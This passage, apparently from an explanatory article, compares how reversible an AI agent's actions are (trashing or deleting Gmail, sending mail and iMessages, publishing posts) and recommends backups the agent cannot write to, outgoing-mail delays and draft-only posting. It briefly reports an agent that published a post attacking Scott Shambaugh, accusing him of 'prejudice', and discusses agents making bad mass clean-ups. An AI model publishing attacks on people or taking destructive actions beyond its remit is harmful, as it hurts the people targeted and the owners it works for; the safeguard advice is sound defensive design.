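| Move an email to Gmail's trash | The owner | Normally 30 days |
| Permanently delete an email | In practice nobody, without a backup | Not applicable |
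| Send an email | The sender, if the mail program delays it | Up to 30 seconds in Gmail's own apps |
| Send an iMessage | The sender | About two minutes |
| Publish a post | Whoever controls the account or site | Any time, but copies remain |

Archiving hundreds of messages is reversible, but the owner has to know which ones the agent moved. OpenClaw's session transcript can help identify them. Mail in the trash is recoverable only for a limited time, so an owner who doesn't check it for a month may lose messages.

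A backup gives the owner longer to recover deleted mail. Gog can copy a mailbox to another location, verify the copy and export it as text files. This would preserve the text of the messages, though an export alone does not put them back in Gmail. The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't write, or a bad clean-up could damage both the mailbox and the backup.

Sent messages are harder to undo because the recipient has a copy. Gmail's "undo" button works by holding an email briefly before sending it, but emails that a program sends through Google's developer interface aren't held. The harness can add a longer delay by keeping each outgoing email in a queue for, say, ten minutes. Apple lets a sender withdraw an iMessage within two minutes of sending it, but the recipient may already have read it, and withdrawing 500 messages one at a time, each within its two-minute limit, is impractical.

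Public posts can be removed for longer than other actions can be undone, but removing them may achieve the least because people may already have quoted them. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could take the post down from the agent's site. However, Shambaugh had already written about it, and Willison had quoted the agent's comment announcing it, including its accusation of "prejudice", on a page the operator doesn't control. It makes sense for the agent to only draft posts and emails to people outside the household. It can archive mail itself, with a cap and a record of what moved, since the worst result is an afternoon of putting mail back.
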